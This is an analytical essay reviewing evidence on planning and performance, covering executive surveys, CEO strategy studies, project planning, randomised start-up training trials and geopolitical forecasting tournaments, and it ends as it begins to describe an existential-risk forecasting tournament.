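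Executives greatly overestimate the correlation between planning and financial performance. In three surveys of 136 executives in total, the average estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, at least five times the measured correlation of 0.12. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that planning accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in financial results, whereas 0.12 means it accounts for 1.4 per cent. Mittal attributes the overestimate to confirmation bias, since executives tend to remember the plans that worked.

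Some of the executives may not have clearly understood what a correlation of 0.60 means, and Mittal and Sridhar also cite a large survey in which half the participants believed that planning had no association with financial performance. But managers who do expect such a strong association are poor judges of their own planning, and many of the surveys in these meta-analyses depend on their judgement.

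### Chief executives who decide systematically

For *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (2020), Yang, Christensen and colleagues interviewed 262 Harvard Business School alumni for about an hour each instead of using the usual questionnaire. Most were chief executives, and all worked at manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain or Canada. Each executive described three recent strategic changes and how the firm had arrived at them. Two trained listeners independently scored the answers on 14 practices, from 1 for relying on instinct to 5 for following a consistent process based on evidence. The practices included looking for opportunities before trouble arrived, stating assumptions where data were lacking, comparing alternatives using similar information, and later checking results against the original assumptions.

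Average scores ranged from 1.56 to 3.89, even among people who had attended the same school, and industry explained almost none of the difference. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.92 times as many employees (1.58 times in US Census Bureau records) and annual employment growth 4.7 percentage points higher. Over five years the growth difference was 9.5 points, much less than 4.7 points a year would add up to, so the advantage may fade or the estimates may be noisy.

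Using census records avoids common-source bias, but the records ended in 2016 and the interviews took place in 2017 and 2018. The growth therefore came before the researchers measured the strategy process, and a firm that had grown quickly may have needed a more orderly way of making decisions.

The version published in *Management Science*, *How Do Chief Executive Officers Make Strategy?* (2025), has stronger evidence. Firms with more structured practices were also more profitable, especially in industries where strategy is more complex. The advantage seemed to come from appointing chief executives with a structured style, not from lasting features of the firms, which makes it less likely that the firms had always been well run. However, a board that appoints a methodical chief executive may be changing many other things at the same time, and a methodical person may also be better at hiring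 or controlling costs.

Power & Market's *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?*, a commentary on the published study, points out that a firm can follow every step of the process and still choose badly, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good strategy. A high score also doesn't require much paperwork. In University of Colorado Boulder's *The secret behind successful CEOs* (2026), Yang gives the example of Procter & Gamble under A. G. Lafley, where discussions focused on where to invest and what would have to be true for the investment to succeed, rather than on endless slides.

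Executives who scored one standard deviation higher for structure took 28 per cent longer, on average, to reach a decision. They also made 13 per cent more decisions and carried them out no more slowly. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether these executives' firms did better because of the method, the extra time or both.

A change in Harvard's required strategy course gave the study a good way to examine where the habits come from. When the economist Michael Porter took over the course in 1983, he replaced broad discussion of general management with systematic analysis of competitors, customers, suppliers and possible new rivals, and the course gave less attention to carrying strategies out. Students who graduated just before and just after the change should otherwise have been much alike, so a sharp difference in their scores would probably be due to the course. This kind of comparison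 is called a regression discontinuity.

Decades later, executives who had taken Porter's course made more deliberate choices about which markets to compete in. They also scored lower on implementation, though this result was not significant in every version of the analysis.

The discontinuity identifies the effect of education on how executives make strategy, but not the effect of their strategy process on their firms' performance. To estimate the second effect, researchers would need to find a similar jump in the performance of firms run by graduates from either side of 1983. Even such a jump would be hard to interpret, because the course seems to have improved one part of the process and weakened another, and it may have taught students other useful things. Researchers who run randomised trials of training also have to show which part of it helped.

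### How much of a project to spend planning

Hardly any of this research measures planning effort. One exception is *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of 33 samples with 1,885 teams. It found an average correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, and the relationship was stronger for the quality of planning than for its quantity. Most of the studies were small, many relied on team members' self-reports, and long-term follow-up was lacking.

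Projects offer better data on the amount of planning, because they have a start, an end and a budget, and a manager can estimate what share of the work went into planning. Serrador and Turner (2015), in *What is Enough Planning?*, surveyed 859 people about 1,386 projects. They found that success rose with the share of effort spent on planning until that share reached 25 per cent, and then fell. The average share was 15 per cent. After correcting for other influences, they found that the relationship explained 15 per cent of the variation in success. It was stronger for broad measures of success than for keeping to time, budget and scope.

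If the curve is a simple symmetrical one, raising planning's share from 5 to 15 per cent would bring three times the gain of raising it from 15 to 25, and going on to 35 would cancel that second gain. The typical project would then benefit from more planning, but much less than a project that had barely planned. Hirsch's *How much planning for an organizational change is “enough”?* cites a 2014 study by Choo that also found that projects can plan too little or too much.

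An inverted U could also appear if extra planning had no effect. Suppose a team plans for 20 days and expects the work to take another 80, so planning is 20 per cent of the total. If the work goes badly and takes 180 days, the share falls to 10 per cent. Too little planning then seems to have caused the failure, when in fact the overrun lowered the share. At the other end of the curve, a team may plan for a long time because nobody agrees on what the project is for. Serrador (2012), in *The importance of the planning phase to project success*, cites a study by Choma and Bhat in which the projects that took longest to plan had the worst results, and notes that long planning may be a sign of a project already in trouble.

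Serrador and Turner's respondents also reported on their own projects, which is usually a weak basis for a figure as precise as 25 per cent. Few people record how many hours they spend planning, and someone who remembers a project failing may decide that its planning was inadequate. Serrador describes researchers studying software projects who similarly suspected that people might assume a late project must have had an unrealistic plan.

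Serrador's review found much stronger relationships than the later survey. In the studies he summarised, planning explained about a third of the variation in success on average. Most of these studies measured how good or complete the plans were, not how much work went into them. In one study of building projects, the 17 with the most completely defined plans came in 3 per cent under budget on average, while the other 61 went 13 per cent over. Dvir, Raz and Shenhar found that effort spent on planning procedures mattered less than defining what the finished product had to do. Choma and Bhat found poor results both among projects that had left out important parts of the plan and among those that had planned the longest.

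For the water utility, these findings apply mainly to building the reservoir once the board has chosen it. A project team usually takes the aim as given and finds out within a few years whether it has succeeded. The board therefore cannot use the 25 per cent figure to decide how long to spend choosing between a reservoir and a pipeline.

### Planning in unstable environments

In theory, planning could be worth either more or less when conditions change quickly. Findings go out of date sooner and delays do more harm, which makes planning less valuable. But there is also more to find out, and a firm that ignores a change may suffer badly.

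Early field studies also seemed to disagree. *Strategic Decision Processes* (1984), by James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell, found that firms in an industry with an unstable environment tended to perform worse the more exhaustive their approach to strategic decisions was. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) studied decisions at a small group of microcomputer companies in a market that was changing extremely fast. The teams that decided quickly considered more alternatives than the slow ones, and such quick decisions were associated with better performance.

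These results are compatible if analysing exhaustively is different from considering many options. A team that compares four options side by side for two months may learn more of what it needs than a team that spends a year studying one option in detail. In the stopping model, the first team has a shorter time constant, so it gets most of the benefit before delay does much harm. Reverse causation may also partly explain Fredrickson and Mitchell's result, because a firm that is losing money has good reason to analyse its next decision more thoroughly.

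Hamann and colleagues found that planning was more strongly related to performance in organisations facing high environmental uncertainty than in those with more stable surroundings. Their result covers corporate planning in general, which includes setting goals and coordinating departments as well as analysing particular decisions. A firm could therefore gain from revising its goals in a yearly planning cycle and still lose from analysing each decision exhaustively. The result is not especially secure, because Miller and Cardinal had found that environmental uncertainty made little difference, and Hamann and colleagues warn that their effects depend on how researchers measured planning and performance.

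George and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that their evidence contradicts critics who think planning makes organisations inflexible. They compared sectors and countries but not stable and unstable environments, and planning could still do harm in a minority of settings even though its average effect was positive. The chief-executive study doesn't settle the question either, because it found that structured practices were associated with a larger advantage in strategically complex industries, and complexity is different from instability. Slow analysis may help with a decision that has many connected parts if those parts stay as they are, but much less if they change before the analysis is finished.

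The water utility is closer to the first case, since rainfall patterns and population usually change over decades. A microcomputer company in the 1980s was clearly in the second. For an organisation like that, Eisenhardt's findings support comparing more options in less time, although they come from a handful of firms in one industry.

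## Randomised trials of strategy training for entrepreneurs

Random assignment would remove the main doubts about these surveys. It is hard to arrange with large companies, but founders of new businesses will often accept free training from a well-known business school. Since 2016, researchers based mainly in Italy and Britain have used such courses to test what they call a scientific approach to decisions.

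### What the founders learn

A founder who follows this approach states a theory of why the business should work, derives hypotheses from it, tests them, and compares the results with a standard chosen beforehand. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, give the example of a founder planning an online platform for laundry shops in Milan. The founder believes that the shops close before many professionals finish work, that this especially bothers dual-career families, and that these families would pay more for longer hours.

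The founder then turns each of these beliefs into a hypothesis that could be false. For example, the founder might predict that at least half of dual-career families in Milan would like a laundry service with longer hours, and then survey a representative sample. Writing down the 50 per cent before seeing any answers makes it harder to treat 30 per cent as good news. The survey might also show that families like the longer hours but want home delivery instead of a late collection point. The founder could then keep the part of the theory about hours and revise the part about collection.

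The control group learns nearly all the same material. In the two trials that Coali and colleagues followed, both groups attended eight three-hour sessions. They filled in the Business Model Canvas, a nine-box chart of things like customers, costs and sources of revenue, and learned to run interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which offer different customers different versions of something to see which does better. Only the treated founders learned to use the chart to set out a theory and the other tools to test it, while control founders used the tools however they liked. Each instructor taught both kinds of class, and the groups met at different times so that they wouldn't discuss the training with each other.

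The trials therefore compare methods of planning rather than amounts of it. But founders who spend the same number of hours in class may spend different amounts of time planning afterwards. A founder with a list of hypotheses to test may well think for longer before acting, and the results include the effect of any extra time.

### Quitting, changing course and earning money

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, which followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. The start-ups that received the training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out.

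A sample of 116 is small, so Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues ran three more trials and pooled all four in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024). The p-value in the last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a revenue gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Trial | Firms | Effect on chance of quitting (percentage points) | Effect on revenue (euros) | p-value for revenue |
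|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 | 10,799 | 0.125 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 | 1,517 | 0.136 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 | 3,254 | 0.027 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 | 12,228 | 0.164 |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 | 6,999 | 0.030 |

The evidence that training makes firms more likely to abandon their idea is fairly strong. About a third of all the firms did so while the researchers were following them. Training raised the chance of abandonment by 9.8 percentage points, and trained firms quit about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

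The first trial's finding on changes of direction held up less well. Camuffo and colleagues counted a change as radical if a firm greatly altered what it offered or whom it served. Across the four trials, training had no clear effect on the average number of radical changes, but it made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two.

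The revenue result is much weaker than its p-value suggests. Average revenue was 15,754 euros, with a standard deviation of 83,052. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned almost 1.5 million euros. That firm alone raised its group's average by about 3,900 euros. If it had been randomly assigned to the other group, the gap between the groups would have changed by about 7,800 euros, which is more than the whole estimated effect.

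The p-value also depends on how it is calculated. The simple correlation between training and revenue was 0.04, and in a sample of 759, chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. Camuffo and colleagues got a p-value of 0.03 by adjusting for the trial and the instructor, and by clustering founders by class when they estimated the uncertainty. Both steps are standard, but clustering can make a result look too certain when there are few classes. Still, all four trials found a positive effect, which would happen about one time in 16 if each was equally likely to go either way. I think the training probably raised early revenue, but the figure of 6,999 euros is unreliable.

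The course changed founders' habits only slightly, which is one reason to expect a modest effect. Research assistants scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, from 0 to 5, and training raised the average score by 0.32. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that a full point would be worth about 20,000 euros in revenue. Their estimate assumes that training affected revenue only through the scored habits, and it is at least as uncertain as the original revenue figure.

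The revenue data cover at most 16 months in Italy and 9 in London. Many start-ups have barely begun to sell by then, so early revenue is a poor guide to which will succeed.

### Whether founders gave up the right ideas

Quitting early helps the founder if the idea would have failed, because they can put the remaining time and money into something better. It hurts the founder if the idea would have succeeded, and it makes little difference if they have nothing better to do.

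Camuffo and colleagues explain the extra quitting with a model in which founders pursue an idea if they estimate that its chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise they switch to another idea that seems likely to pass, or quit if they don't have one. A clear theory helps founders pick better ideas to start with, which should reduce quitting. But it also makes them more aware of how an idea could fail, so they set a higher threshold, which should increase quitting. Since treated founders quit more, Camuffo and colleagues conclude that the higher threshold has the stronger effect. They worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so the trials don't test it independently.

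A higher threshold could make founders too critical. To test this, Coali and colleagues followed up with the 382 founders from the 2017 Milan trial and the Turin trial about five years later.

| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Quit during the trial (%) | 45.3 | 31.8 |
| Quit by 2023 (%) | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Launched a company from the idea by 2023 (%) | 18.9 | 12.5 |
| New projects started since, per founder interviewed | 0.81 | 0.48 |

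This is roughly what one would expect if the training mostly got founders to drop ideas sooner that they would have dropped eventually anyway. If it had made them reject many good ideas, the treated group should have launched fewer companies.

The follow-up has serious gaps, though. Interviewers reached 154 of the 190 treated founders but only 128 of the 192 in the control group, and the researchers filled in the rest from web searches. Among founders who answered, 75 per cent of the treated group and 79 per cent of the control group had quit, a difference of under 4 points instead of 6. Coali and colleagues put more weight on a 12-point advantage in survival among projects that were still active when the trial ended. But the training had already influenced which projects those were, so the groups in that comparison are no longer randomised. Across all 382 projects, the difference in survival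 was about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

The later revenue figures are also inconclusive. Among the new companies, average revenue in 2022 was about 720,000 euros in the treated group and 415,000 in the control group, but median revenue was lower in the treated group, at 57,000 euros compared with 100,000. A few very successful companies probably account for the treated group's higher average.

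Coali and colleagues also examined the quality of the abandoned ideas. Outside investors or lenders had funded one of the projects that treated founders dropped (1.2 per cent) and one of those that control founders dropped (1.6 per cent). Two professional consultants scored the founders' original pitches without knowing who had received which training. The ideas that treated founders dropped did not score higher, which is mildly reassuring. However, the consultants gave projects that raised money an average of 40.4 out of 100 and the others 37.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since the scores were so poor at separating funded from unfunded projects, they might also fail to identify good ideas that founders had wrongly abandoned.

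Testing can also lead founders to reject ideas that would have worked if they had persisted. Gambardella and Messinese (2025), in *Design- and Theory-Based Approaches to Strategic Decisions*, randomly assigned 308 early-stage founders to theory-based training, design-based training or a control group, and followed them for about a year and a half. All three groups received the same number of hours of training. Design-based training teaches founders to imagine a future they want and act in ways that might bring it about. Costa, in *The Two Opposing Strategies for Decision-Making in Uncertain Conditions*, compares this with the approach of Airbnb's founders, who knocked on doors in New York to persuade the first hosts to join. The theory-based approach is closer to that of Dropbox's founders, who built a minimal product to test whether there was a market.

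Founders with theory-based training quit sooner and more often than those with design-based training. The theory-trained founders who continued performed better on average, possibly in part because more of the weaker projects had already ended. Design-trained founders kept going even when they were pessimistic, and they produced more breakthroughs. Costa reports that, among start-ups built on patents, design-trained founders averaged more than 17,000 euros in revenue and committed to their ideas at a 45 per cent higher rate than theory-trained founders.

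A water board with one reservoir has more reason to use the theory-based method than an investor with stakes in fifty start-ups, because the investor can accept many failures for the sake of one breakthrough and the board can't. Before drilling begins, for example, the board could write down which test results would make it abandon the site. But its most important assumption is about how much water the region will use in forty years, and no survey can establish that within a few months.

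### Which businesses gain from the method

*Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) analyses the London trial in more detail. The trial's 261 firms are also in the pooled study, so the paper's results can't count as separate confirmation of that study. Before the course, each founder estimated the probability of making a radical change to the business. Novelli and Spina took a low probability as a sign that the firm's strategy was already well developed.

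Training was associated with revenue about 13 per cent lower than in the control group for firms with an average level of development, and 38 per cent higher for firms one standard deviation more developed. The estimated effect changes from negative to positive when a founder sees about a 37 per cent chance of radical change.

Two fitness companies illustrate the difference. One hasn't decided whether to offer a gym in a van, trainers who visit homes or small neighbourhood units, while the other has settled on small gyms in containers. The scientific approach leads the undecided company to question everything, which delays sales. The other company only has to improve the details. In line with this explanation, training made founders with undeveloped strategies less certain about their future revenue. The loss may be temporary, since the trial lasted only nine months and some of the rethinking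 could help later.

I'm not sure this pattern would hold up in another trial. In a 2021 draft, *When Innovators Act Like Scientists*, Novelli and Spina instead divided the firms by whether they were legally registered. Registered firms gained more, which fits the later result, but researchers who can divide a sample in several ways are more likely to find a striking difference by chance. The other trials also don't fit the pattern well. None of the projects in the 2017 Milan trial or the Turin trial had any revenue when the course began, and most had no prototype, yet the estimated effect of training on revenue was positive in both.

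The London data also show that the average effect depends on the measure. In the pooled study, training raised revenue in London by an estimated 12,228 euros. Novelli and Spina used the logarithm of revenue and found a slightly negative effect. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. Logarithms reduce the influence of firms with very large sales, so a few such firms could explain the positive estimate in euros.

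In a trial in Tanzania, Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025, *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*) taught one group of agribusiness entrepreneurs to develop a theory before collecting evidence, and another to rely on evidence without first developing a theory. The theory-first group performed better and made more coordinated changes, altering both the core of the business and its daily operations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this coordination explains the better performance. If they are right, the method helps partly by showing entrepreneurs how their decisions fit together, which separate tests may miss.

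Trials that give businesses more help, instead of teaching them a different method, have had less encouraging results. *The Profits of Wisdom* (Bardasi, Gassier and colleagues, 2017) compared classes alone with classes plus visits from a business coach for women who ran small businesses in urban Tanzania. Classes alone had no measurable effect. The women who also had a coach adopted more new practices, but their revenue and profits were no higher on average. Experienced owners benefited from the coaching, while inexperienced ones lost revenue. Novelli and Spina describe a trial in Ghana in which tailors who received advice from a consulting firm changed their practices and invested more, but earned lower profits on average.

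None of these trials varied only the time owners spent planning, because a coach or consultant brings new advice as well as extra time. They do show that a business can adopt more of the recommended practices without earning more.

### Average effects and unique strategies

*Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* (2026), an article in *Strategy Science*, makes a more general objection to research of this kind. If a good strategy has to be different from everyone else's, the average effect of a choice across thousands of firms may be of little use to a single company. A company usually makes a major strategic decision once, and the result depends on many other choices particular to that company. A government that subsidises mosquito nets, by contrast, needs to know only whether subsidies help on average, because it is dealing with millions of people.

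The article illustrates this with data on whether founders should name firms after themselves. In millions of yearly records from European firms, return on assets was three percentage points higher at firms named after their founders than at other firms, and the estimate was extremely precise. A machine-learning method estimated the effect for each firm, and about 39 per cent of these estimates were negative. The firm's size, ownership, country and industry together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation, so a founder could not have used them to predict whether the firm would gain or lose. A bigger sample would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it would not help the firms that lose.

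Estimates for individual firms contain errors, so the true share of firms that would lose may differ from 39 per cent. A founder who knows nothing else about the decision should still follow the average, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. But founders usually know a good deal about their own business, and they can't learn from the average how to use that knowledge.

This objection largely does not apply to the scientific approach, as the article accepts. The article praises the training trials because they test a way of building a theory for a particular firm. A laundry platform and a fitness company can both use the method and reach different strategies. Founders can also use it for many decisions, so its average effect matters more to them than the average effect of a choice they will make only once.

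The reply is incomplete because the method's effect may vary between firms. If Novelli and Spina are right, a founder with an undeveloped strategy could lose sales by following advice that helps the average firm. The trials also trained only a few hundred founders, and most of their competitors had presumably never heard of the method. If every competitor learned it, founders would still save the time they now waste on bad ideas, but any advantage from spotting good opportunities first would shrink.

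## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same events, and researchers compare their accuracy. Forecasts are far easier to score than start-up decisions. Revenue depends on so much besides good decisions that trials with 759 firms gave only a rough estimate of the scientific approach's effect. In contrast, one person can answer a hundred forecasting questions in a year, and the outcomes of most are known within months. Tournaments therefore provide unusually good data on whether people who think for longer judge the future better, though judging the future is only one part of planning.

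### How a tournament scores a forecast

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a competition among five university groups to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. Each group recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

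One question, released in November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. He did, so a forecaster who had given this a 75 per cent chance would get a Brier score of (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If Assad had left office, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way. Some researchers count only the first of the two squared differences, which halves the scores and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

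The Brier score rewards honesty. On the scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q should expect a score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only if the forecaster reports p. The second term remains however honest the forecaster is, and its size depends on the event. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only about 0.02 for an event with a 2 per cent chance. Low scores on rare events may therefore just mean that the questions were easy, so researchers need to compare forecasters on the same questions.

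Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, and their scores were averages over the days it was open. If the event happened, someone who said 60 per cent for the first half of that time and 90 per cent for the second would score 0.17, while someone who stayed at 60 per cent would score 0.32.

### Time spent on each question

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined over 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 questions over two years. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. For the rest of the two years, the 100 people who had done best after the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the 100 who had done worst.

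Mellers and colleagues measured deliberation time as how long a forecaster viewed a question before answering it. They recorded it only in the second year, and took logarithms so that a few very long sessions wouldn't dominate. They give the average as 3.6 minutes in the text but label the same number as seconds in a table, so the length of a typical session is unclear. The measure also misses any thinking done away from the website, and presumably includes time when the page was open but the forecaster wasn't thinking about the question. They measured updating by the number of forecasts each person made per question, which averaged 1.58.

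| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 |
| Deliberation time | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.07 |

Deliberation time accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and intelligence and political knowledge for about 5 per cent each. Ability probably matters more than this, because a correlation tends to shrink when nearly everyone in the sample is able, and the forecasters did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of careful reasoning.

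The figure for updating partly reflects timing, because forecasting is easier a week before a question closes than three months before. When Mellers and colleagues used only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. The association with deliberation time remained, so later forecasts can't fully explain it.

Motivation might explain why forecasters who deliberated for longer were more accurate. The researchers didn't decide how long anyone spent on a question, and they paid people the same however accurate they were. Someone who enjoys world politics will probably spend longer on a question, but will also read more news and care more about getting the answer right. Making a bored forecaster spend twice as long might achieve very little. People who deliberated for longer also tended to answer fewer questions, so they may have stuck to subjects they knew.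 After adjusting for ability, knowledge, training, teamwork and the other measures of effort, Mellers and colleagues found that deliberating for one standard deviation longer went with only a 0.13 standard deviation improvement in accuracy.

The Good Judgment Project randomised training and teamwork, but not how long forecasters spent on each question. To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would have to give some forecasters five minutes per question and others half an hour.

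### Forty-five minutes of training

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, extend existing trends and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, which received extra advice on working together.

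Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, but the probability course improved it more. This is an unusually direct comparison of methods, since the two courses took the same time. However, it tests a short lesson for forecasters, whereas scenario planning in organisations is a much larger exercise with other aims.

The second year repeated the probability course. It also put 60 of the best forecasters from the first year, roughly the top 2 per cent, into elite teams as "superforecasters". These are the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

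| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, training lowered the score by about 8 or 9 per cent at each stage. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a course lasting less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. Training's correlation of 0.17 with accuracy means that trained forecasters did better by about a third of a standard deviation. This is more than twice the adjusted difference for one standard deviation of extra deliberation on every question. Training had almost no correlation with deliberation time, so it probably didn't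 work by making people think for longer.

Teamwork helped at least as much, perhaps partly because it led to more effort. Team members deliberated for longer and updated their forecasts more often, and because forecasters were randomly chosen to join teams, teamwork probably caused some of that difference. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed the teams' conversations and found that more cooperative teams forecast better, as did teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities.

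The superforecasters' first-week forecasts were slightly better than those of untrained people working alone in the last week. The researchers chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy, so their lead isn't a clean estimate of what elite teams add. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their success shows that forecasting skill exists, but we can't tell from it how much talent, effort and skilled teammates each contributed.

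Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit training and teamwork with improvements of roughly 10 per cent each. They credit better statistical methods of combining forecasts, which took no extra effort from forecasters, with a further 35 per cent over a simple average. One such method gives more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts, then moves the combined probability away from 50 per cent, because each person holds only part of the evidence.

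Forecasters who use good methods can still be surprised. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such events had happened in the past, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The advantage of training can be seen only over a long series of questions.

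### Adding steps to the analysis

Intelligence agencies have also tried to improve judgement by making analysts follow set procedures. One of the most popular is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations and all the evidence, marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

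Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as his language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By the rules of probability, the most likely tribe had a 46 per cent chance of being his.

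In the ACH group, 36 per cent of analysts chose that tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Random guessing would have given 25 per cent. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29, so a useful benefit is still possible.

The analysts' written work shows that ACH made them more thorough, since 92 per cent of those using it took account of all 12 facts, compared with 68 per cent of the others. But only 12 per cent of those using ACH considered the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52 per cent of the others. The largest tribe had nine times as many members as the smallest, so the evidence had to favour the smallest by nine to one just to make the two equally likely. ACH has no step for taking tribe sizes into account. Analysts using it were also less consistent in scoring the evidence, and nine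 of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid.

Only five of these analysts followed ACH's central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, so its supporters could object that most didn't use it properly. The experiment therefore tests ACH as newly trained analysts apply it, which is what matters to an agency deciding whether to teach it. Perfect use might give better results.

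*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities from the same experiment and found them less coherent and marginally less accurate in the ACH group. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and ACH again did not improve coherence. An earlier study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, did find that ACH reduced bias towards an initial belief among people with no experience of analysis, though not among experienced analysts.

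What the two courses taught may explain much of the difference. The 45-minute probability course taught forecasters to begin with base rates, the frequencies of similar events, while the half-day ACH course taught a procedure that leaves them out. Extra steps are unlikely to help much if they distract from the most useful information.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The questions in the Good Judgment studies stayed open for a little over three months on average, a very short time for a strategist. Tetlock's earlier research, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about the following one to five years. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and often did no better than a simple rule based on past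 frequencies. The experts had little reason to do their best, however, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no contest.

Evidence for longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked for old long-range forecasts to score, points out that these forecasts are often too vague to judge right or wrong. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still collects the figures it refers to.

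In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) could score some forecasts because Tetlock had asked precise questions in 1988 and 1997. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various states were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

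Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and non-specialists averaged 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known beforehand. When they gave a state more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

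Average error also grew faster with each extra year of forecast length for borders than for nuclear weapons, by about 0.005 compared with 0.002. Moving from a 5-year to a 25-year forecast therefore added about 0.10 to the error for borders and 0.04 for nuclear weapons. The limit on foresight may therefore differ between parts of the same plan.

The nuclear result depends heavily on three countries, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in those years. These few events also count several times, at different horizons and in both rounds of questions, so specialists who happened to be right about Pakistan and North Korea would look skilled across much of the data.

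The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so the specialists' success came from what they already knew and is hard to attribute to long analysis. These data don't show whether spending an hour on each country would have improved the forecasts.

Most people who gave a risk of 10 per cent or more for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods. A simple calculation would probably have helped them. If an event has a 10 per cent chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The water utility could make the same mistake with droughts, and the same calculation would correct it.

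For the most important events, even a good score may mean little. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, while non-specialists said 18 per cent. The specialists scored better because no weapon was used, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which estimate was closer to the true risk.

### Months of argument about existential risk

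If people can't settle a long-range question by checking track records or waiting for the outcome, they might still learn from each other's arguments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

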